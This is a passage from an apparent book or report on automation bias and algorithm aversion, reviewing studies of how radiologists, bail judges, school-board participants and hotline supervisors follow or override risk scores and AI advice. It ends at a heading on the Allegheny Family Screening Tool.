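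Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not prompt them. A supervisor who hears about the ex-partner and still accepts the low score makes a commission error. A supervisor who never reads about the ex-partner in the notes, because nothing on the screen suggested danger, makes an omission error.

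*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested for commission errors. They gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to rate, each with an AI's suggested rating, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A clinic would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong this often. The results also don't show whether the radiologists looked less carefully at the images or looked carefully and then discounted what they saw.

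Omission errors occur in the same field. Other researchers found that incorrect prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Giving some cases less attention can be sensible. Reading the notes for 200 calls a week, at ten minutes each, would take the hotline supervisor 33 hours. Skimming the calls with low scores saves time and does little harm if the model is good. But the supervisor will then find the model's mistakes mainly among the high-scoring families they look at closely, and will have few chances to learn that the model also misses dangerous cases.

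If this account is right, people will defer more when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that clinicians defer more when an output is harder to verify.

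The evidence is less clear on whether a heavy workload has the same effect, though it ought to. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. This may be because consulting the tool and checking its output both take time, so a hurried person may skip either.

### Base rates and repeated advice

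People often misread a prediction because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the outcome is. Suppose a mammogram detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Many people, including physicians, put the figure near 80 per cent.

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when people who overstate a rare outcome get advice from a model that does the same. They asked 46 British adults to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a model's advice. The participants had read that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. Dengue cases made up about 90 per cent of the other model's training data, so it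 diagnosed dengue far too often. Each participant worked through 60 cases with each model.

Participants largely ignored the lopsided model. When it was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to its answer only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced model. They also followed its mistakes less often. When it was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the balanced model.

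The lopsided model still influenced them. Its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. Their first answers, given before they saw any advice on each case, also moved towards dengue as the session went on. Some of this may have been reasonable, since repeated diagnoses of dengue give some reason to suspect an outbreak.

A supervisor could react the same way to a model that gives too many high scores. They might override many of those scores and still come to see the county's families as more dangerous than they are. Someone reading the county's record of overrides would then see healthy scepticism, even though the scores had influenced the supervisor's judgement.

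The experiment was small, its participants were laypeople, and the researchers chose the cases so that each model was right only half the time. On test data, the two models had been right 82 and 73 per cent of the time. Ignoring the advice therefore did less harm than it would with a tool that was right as often as these models usually were.

### Blame

A decision-maker may also follow a recommendation because doing so protects them if the decision turns out badly. The best evidence comes from Albright's (2025) *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which used a change in Kentucky's bail law as a natural experiment.

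Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer in Kentucky would phone a judge, describe the case and the defendant, and get a decision within minutes. The officer had already used a checklist to score the defendant from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added seven points. The judge could hear whether the total was low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not hear the total.

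In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough. About 90 per cent of defendants were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32 per cent of all defendants without money bail.

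After this recommendation was introduced, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose from 31 per cent by 15 percentage points, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation did more than pass on information about risk.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are hardly safer than those with 14, but after the law changed in June 2011, only those with 13 received a recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to release them without money bail, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation added an estimated 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent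 of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of about 40 per cent relative to their rate.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change might come from judges who had not considered it before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the level by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If all judges who consider the level respond to it in the same way, they were already using it in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the recommendation's estimated effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

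Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no points. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk", yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

According to Albright, judges get blamed for only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. Suppose a judge regards the blame for a bad release as ten times as bad as detaining someone. That judge will release only defendants whose risk is below 10 per cent. If the legislature's recommendation takes half the blame, the limit rises to 20 per cent, even though the judge's assessment of each defendant is the same. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that after the law some of the blame for a lenient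 choice "may go to the legislature".

The data fit this explanation but do not measure blame. Some judges may instead have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. A recommendation from a software company would lack that authority and might have less effect. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the moderate-high line is imprecise.

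The recommendation changed many close decisions, but judges continued to disregard it in many cases. According to an American Constitution Society (2018) brief on the same reform, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent. This rate includes defendants who paid to get out of jail, so it would probably have risen less than the share released without money bail even if judges had followed the recommendation more often.

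### A price for disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a related idea, in which departing from a recommendation carries a cost of its own. A decision-maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one. At the hotline, visiting is the safe option. Let c₁ be the loss from a needless visit and c₂ the loss from leaving a child in danger. With no recommendation, the supervisor should visit when the chance of harm is above

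c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Now suppose the supervisor suffers an extra loss for any mistake made against the tool's advice. Let d₁ be the extra loss when the tool advises against a visit and the supervisor makes a needless one. Let d₂ be the extra loss when the tool advises a visit, the supervisor sends nobody and a child comes to harm. The supervisor's threshold then depends on the advice:

After "no visit": (c₁ + d₁) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + d₁)

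After "visit": c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + d₂)

With the county's earlier values, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3. The table adds invented figures for the extra losses.

| The tool's advice | Extra loss for a mistake against it | Supervisor visits when risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% |
| "No visit" | 2 | 50% |
| "Visit" | 6 | 10% |

Once the supervisor has heard the call, the family with the violent ex-partner has a 43 per cent risk. If the tool advises against a visit, the supervisor will not go, even though the supervisor knows the risk and the county would want a visit. The county therefore loses the 20 units it would have gained from visiting the 28 such families in the earlier example. When the tool advises a visit, the supervisor will visit families with a risk of only 12 per cent, at a net loss to the county.

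The supervisor is over-relying on the model without making any mistake about the facts. They have correctly combined their private information with the score, but that information no longer affects the decision. Better explanations of the model would not help, but changing how managers treat overrides or withholding recommendations in borderline cases might.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why decision-makers may be reluctant to override a recommendation. The institutional reason is that an override may trigger an audit or a public outcry. The psychological reason is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure losses from the recommended action. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how strong these effects are in any agency.

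The model also explains Kentucky less well than Albright's version does. In the model, a judge would become more lenient because of an added penalty for jailing someone whom the law recommended releasing and who would have behaved. But nobody can see that mistake, so nobody can blame the judge for it. The judge might still feel uneasy, but protection from blame for a bad release is a simpler explanation. At the hotline, both mechanisms could affect the supervisor's decision. A low score would give the supervisor an excuse if an unvisited child came to harm, and a high score would make the supervisor afraid not to order a visit.

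### Priorities

A score can change decisions even when it comes without a recommendation and nobody is there to assign blame. In Green and Chen's study, participants made simulated decisions about bail and home-improvement loans. They were shown only a percentage, and their choices affected no real defendant or applicant, but seeing the percentage changed how much weight they gave to risk.

To detect this, the researchers had a quarter of the participants estimate the risk for each defendant or applicant, while the rest made decisions about the same people. They used the average estimates to represent the risk that the decision-makers perceived, because asking the decision-makers to estimate it before deciding would have drawn their attention to risk. Half of each group saw the score.

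In the bail task, at a perceived risk of 30 per cent, participants who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant than those who did not see it, but at 60 per cent they were 8.7 points more likely to do so.

In the loan task, the score lowered the estimated risk of default for most applicants, and the average estimate fell from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. Rejections should have fallen sharply as a result, but the rejection rate was 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the score raised the chance of rejection from 8.7 to 18.8 per cent.

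Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk. An agency could not detect such a shift by asking its staff.

Differences in incentives could also explain the loan result. Participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, but those who made decisions could not. The decision-makers may therefore have given the score less attention and lowered their risk estimates by less, rather than become more cautious. This explanation fits the bail task less well, because there the score made decisions follow risk more closely. An experiment that paid both groups for careful work would help to show which explanation is right.

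### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to expert advice in general, and whether they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants in their three Dutch experiments acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for predicted performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to follow. Half read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm and half that it came from human consultants. Both groups read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

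In the first two experiments, few participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Among 605 members of the public in the first, 11.5 per cent did so when the score came from the algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. In the third, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the odds of following the algorithm were about 46 per cent lower than the odds of following the consultants.

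These results are evidence against a general tendency to obey algorithms. But the written evaluation was next to the score, so participants did not have to look for contrary evidence, and omission errors were almost impossible. If the score really was 95 per cent accurate, participants may also have under-relied on it by preferring a few lines from a personnel officer.

The second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Among participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent followed the score when she had a typical Dutch surname and 12.3 per cent when she was called El Amrani, a common Moroccan-Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The evidence is weak, since the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). They had also expected the effect to be stronger for the algorithm, because they thought people would feel freer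 to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supported it. If anything, the effect was stronger for the human consultants, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials who checked the flagged families by hand had not corrected the bias. Many respondents mentioned the scandal unprompted. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

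Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the same recommendation than White defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given these judges less political cover. If so, the disparity came from unequal fear of blame, which a test for individual judges' stereotypes would not detect.

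### Ignoring good advice

People also neglect predictions that would help them. One form of this is algorithm aversion, a term from 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it, even if it remains fairly accurate overall. Von Felten and colleagues interpret their participants' distrust of the dengue-prone model as algorithm aversion. Other researchers have documented the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", so neither tendency is universal.

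Experts can neglect advice without rejecting it, as the radiologists did when they gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Judges may also resist advice because they dislike the idea of software replacing or monitoring them. Green and Chen cite ethnographic research that found this reaction to risk tools.

Trials suggest that doctors can gain little from using a language model even when the model is very good at the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading model, while they worked through written cases. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. It is unclear from the scores whether the doctors distrusted the model's answers or failed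 to ask it the right questions.

Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about how to manage patients, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. Any useful private information the doctors had was not enough to make up for the good advice they failed to use.

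In these written cases, however, the model had all the information the doctor had. A judge or caseworker usually has information the model lacks, so neglecting a score may do less harm, though it can still do some. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

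### Losing the skill to disagree

Staff who always see a score before forming a view get less practice at judging cases without one, so they may later have less to add to the score.

The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews clinical studies that support each possibility. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But in another study, after clinics began using AI routinely, that share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in examinations done without it.

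That is a drop of about a fifth, but the second study only compared examinations before and after the change. Patients or workloads may also have changed, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The study does not show how long any loss lasts. If doctors always have working software, its benefit could outweigh the loss.

For a discretionary decision, lost skill would matter even if the software never failed. A hotline keeps a supervisor in charge partly to recognise unusual calls. If years of reading scores made the supervisor worse at this, following the score would make sense in more and more cases. A measure that compares the supervisor with an ideal user of the same information might then show no over-reliance, even though the county had lost much of the skill it kept the supervisor for.

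### Who defers, and when

Less experienced people are more likely to follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents decided how to manage breast-imaging cases. They chose correctly 84.0 per cent of the time when a language model's risk estimate was right and 67.3 per cent when the researchers had made it wrong. Performance fell significantly among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

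Neither seniority nor knowing how AI works reliably protects against over-reliance. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment lost much of their accuracy, and Sánchez's review includes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

People may also defer more when they have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. In all four that found no automation bias, experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Laboratory results about bail may therefore not apply directly to judges, although 13 studies are too few to separate the effect of expertise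 from that of the task.

Another difference is how easily people can see that the advice is wrong. The Dutch participants were told outright that the low-scoring teacher was good at her job, and most of them ignored the score. The radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in an ambiguous image, and many followed the AI. A hotline supervisor is more like the Dutch participants when a caller says that a violent ex-partner has returned, and more like the radiologists when the warning is a pause in the caller's voice or a detail on page four of an old file.

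Staff seem more likely to neglect a tool when it has made obvious mistakes, when they resent it, or when they have strong views of their own about the case. Those views may be well founded, so it is hard to tell from a high override rate whether staff are neglecting the tool or using what they know.

Fear of blame may lead the same office to defer to some scores and override others. If a child comes to harm after a supervisor decides against a visit, the mistake may reach the newspapers, whereas a needless visit rarely does. A supervisor who worries about this will tend to follow high scores and override low ones, and will send caseworkers to more families than the county's own values justify. An explicit recommendation not to visit could reverse this by reducing the blame a decision-maker would bear, as the recommendation to release seems to have done in Kentucky. An average rate of agreement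 with the tool would not show whether supervisors treat high and low scores differently, so a county that wants to know should count overrides of each separately.

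## Evidence from bail and sentencing

At some bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge receives a printout of the defendant's results on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the printout gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant will miss court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag if the risk of violent crime is raised. It also lists the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores, and gives a recommendation. A separate formula produces the recommendation by combining the scores with other information, such as the charges and how much risk the county will tolerate.

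The judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court before release. The judge also sets the amount of bail and any conditions, such as drug testing. The judge always has access to a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may mention that the defendant has a job or family nearby, and the prosecutor may add details about the arrest. The PSA's scores use none of this information, although the law requires the judge to consider the defendant's ties to the community.

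PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The presiding official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### The forecast from New York

An influential 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, estimated how much courts could gain by following an algorithm. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended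 to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

In simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. Racial disparities also fell. To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges and tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

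These gains apply to a court where the algorithm makes the decisions. If judges decide with the algorithm's help, the gains depend on when the judges follow it.

### Scores that lost influence

Virginia gave its judges a risk tool for felony sentencing in 2003. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so the tool recommended alternatives for some of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores influenced sentences, although judges still made allowances for defendants' youth.

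Judges also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, strict adherence to the recommendations would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people partly because of dangers the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

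Risk scores lost influence over time in Virginia, and did so much faster in Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and just after the change. Releases without a financial condition rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Judges may have lost interest in the scores or learned that the scores added little. In either case, an evaluation that covered only the first weeks would have missed this decline.

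### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of them only if the case number was even. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge ordered a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it, about 75 per cent in both groups.

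The totals are identical despite some changes in the decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
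| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5 per cent of cases with the printout and 69.9 per cent without it, so the printout increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had received, but in this table it is the rate of agreement with recommendations the judge had not seen. Some decisions became harsher with the printout and others more lenient, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

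To assess whether the changed decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, or orders a signature bond for someone who would not. Nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the judge's error rate is unknown. But randomisation makes it possible to estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the algorithm.

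Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and, because of randomisation, the same unknown number N in each would behave well on a signature bond. If 600 people in the first group get a signature bond and behave well, the judge has set needless cash bail for N − 600. If 620 do in the second group, the judge has set needless cash bail for N − 620, which is 20 fewer whatever N is. The opposite error is giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and researchers can count these cases directly.

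Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors. They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They could calculate only a range, because when the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody observed how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

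Whether the tool's extra harshness is a fault depends partly on how bad one thinks a needless bail order is compared with wrongly giving someone a signature bond. For missed court dates, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the tool's only if the needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better, and they did not show that the tool was better at any ratio.

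### Why better agreement changed nothing

These analyses used about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. The scores affected decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the scores were available and 58 per cent when they were not. But among all defendants, 28 per cent of those with available scores were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

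Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found a large gap between the two groups. A tool's accuracy in one place is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere.

The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. The researchers estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If the printout changed roughly one decision in 18, and the type of bail affects one defendant in 20, the effect on misconduct would be just over a quarter of a percentage point, which few trials could detect. Even perfect predictions could achieve little if the decision they inform has so little effect on behaviour. A county that accepts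 this explanation might do better to reconsider cash bail than to look for a better score.

The trial also involved very few decision-makers. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the same judge decided the cases in both groups, while Griffin and colleagues refer to more than one court commissioner. A decision-maker who sees the scores in half of all cases might start to judge the other half differently, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but other judges could respond differently.

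Dane County kept the tool, and its Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that commissioners may use it but need not follow it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and proposes scores based on the expected consequences of each possible decision instead of risk alone.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied a much larger group, the 62 bail judges of a big city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The data cover 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The city's points-based tool recommended detention for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for new crime and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

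Judges can override a tool for two quite different reasons. Some agree with its ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer people. Others think it has ranked particular defendants wrongly. Only the second reason tests whether the judge predicts better than the tool, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

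The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new crime. The first term is in the court's records. The second is harder to find, because judges jailed some of the people whom the tool would have released. The researchers estimate it as follows:

1. For a judge who released 84 per cent of defendants, they take the 84 per cent with the lowest scores. These are the people the tool would have released.
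2. They look at how all 62 judges treated people in this low-scoring group. The court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others.
3. They plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fit a straight line, and extend it to the point where a judge would release everyone. In this example, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent.
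4. They subtract that from the judge's actual rate. If 16 per cent of the people this judge released went on to misbehave, the judge did 2.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

After repeating this for every judge and allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers assumed a straight line, but the results were similar with a curved one. They were also similar when the line was extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with the best and worst cases assumed for everyone else.

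Extending the line for all defendants gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, the same rate a judge would get by releasing people at random. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than random selection, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be well below or above that.

They also point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. The number of incidents, however, would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people charged. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so releasing everyone would have freed 17 more people per 100.

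### The better tenth

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. The researchers could estimate how many such judges there were but could not reliably identify them. They therefore classed all judges as high-skill except those who very probably did worse than the tool, and compared the two groups.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, politics and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear result among the several characteristics tested, so it may be due to chance.

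The groups seemed to differ in how they used private information. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, much as Goldberg's clinicians did worse than equations fitted to their own ratings.

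The reports that judges read before hearings suggest how low-skill judges made mistakes. These judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people whom a court officer had marked as a threat, although this was a good predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges also released a smaller share of unrelated defendants after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for those defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

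In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and money. They also set cash bail less often and ordered drug treatment or supervision more often. Treatment and supervision might themselves prevent misconduct, so some judges may have beaten the tool by helping defendants rather than by predicting their behaviour better.

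### Should judges defer more?

The 90 per cent figure might mean that judges should override less, or it might reflect aims other than preventing misconduct. In this city, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues tested several other aims that might have explained the result. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. When they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent did worse than it. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities in release than the tool would have had, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy doesn't explain the others' errors.

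The objection is much stronger for sentencing, where judges also consider how much a defendant is to blame. Angelova and colleagues say their method is hard to apply where the law gives judges several aims.

The Wisconsin trial, in which the tool alone did worse than the judge, may differ from Angelova and colleagues' result because the two studies compare different things. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Much of the tool's poor result could therefore come from a strict cut-off, even if it ranked defendants as well as the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate constant. Their result supports trusting a tool's ranking, but not necessarily the cut-off chosen for it.

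The hearings also differed. In Dane County, lawyers could tell the judge about the defendant's life. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Judges who learn so little about a defendant have less private information to help them improve on a score.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made such errors was better than leaving every case to the judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how much one minds jailing people needlessly, which is also a reason not to defer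 to it automatically.

Telling all judges to override less would also be poorly targeted, because the better and worse judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode equally often. The worse judges' main problem was that they chose the wrong cases to override. Judges who do not know which group they belong to still have good reason to stop overriding because of an out-of-state address or a terrible case the day before. The evidence gives them much less reason to ignore a credible threat to a witness because the risk score is low.

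### How far the evidence reaches

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They find no sign that judges over-rely on the tools, and cite frequent overrides and the scores' declining influence in Virginia. This is good evidence against the fear that judges will simply follow a computer's recommendations.

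Frequent overrides are only weak evidence that judges never give a score too much weight, because a judge can override a third of recommendations and still accept some of the others without enough thought. In the Wisconsin trial, judges agreed with the tool more often when they saw the printout, but their decisions were no more accurate, so some of the added agreement may have been misplaced. Effects are also not always modest. Kentucky's recommendation to release changed many borderline decisions.

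The review covers mainly English-language research from 2010 to 2025, nearly all of it American, and is not based on an exhaustive search. Many of the underlying studies are weak. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with less incarceration and less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

The tools were also simple. Most added up points for a few facts that a judge could read on the same page and check in a minute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that language models could in theory make predictions from unstructured material such as clinical reports. A judge would find such a prediction much harder to check, and studies of how judges treat a nine-item checklist are weak evidence of how far they would rely on it.

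## Evidence from child protection and job services

Many American counties now give staff at child-abuse hotlines predictive models. These may draw on hundreds of facts about everyone in a household, so they are much harder to check than a bail checklist. The best known is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. It was the first automated prediction tool of this kind in child protection, and the imaginary hotline in the earlier chapters works in much the same way.

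### The Allegheny tool

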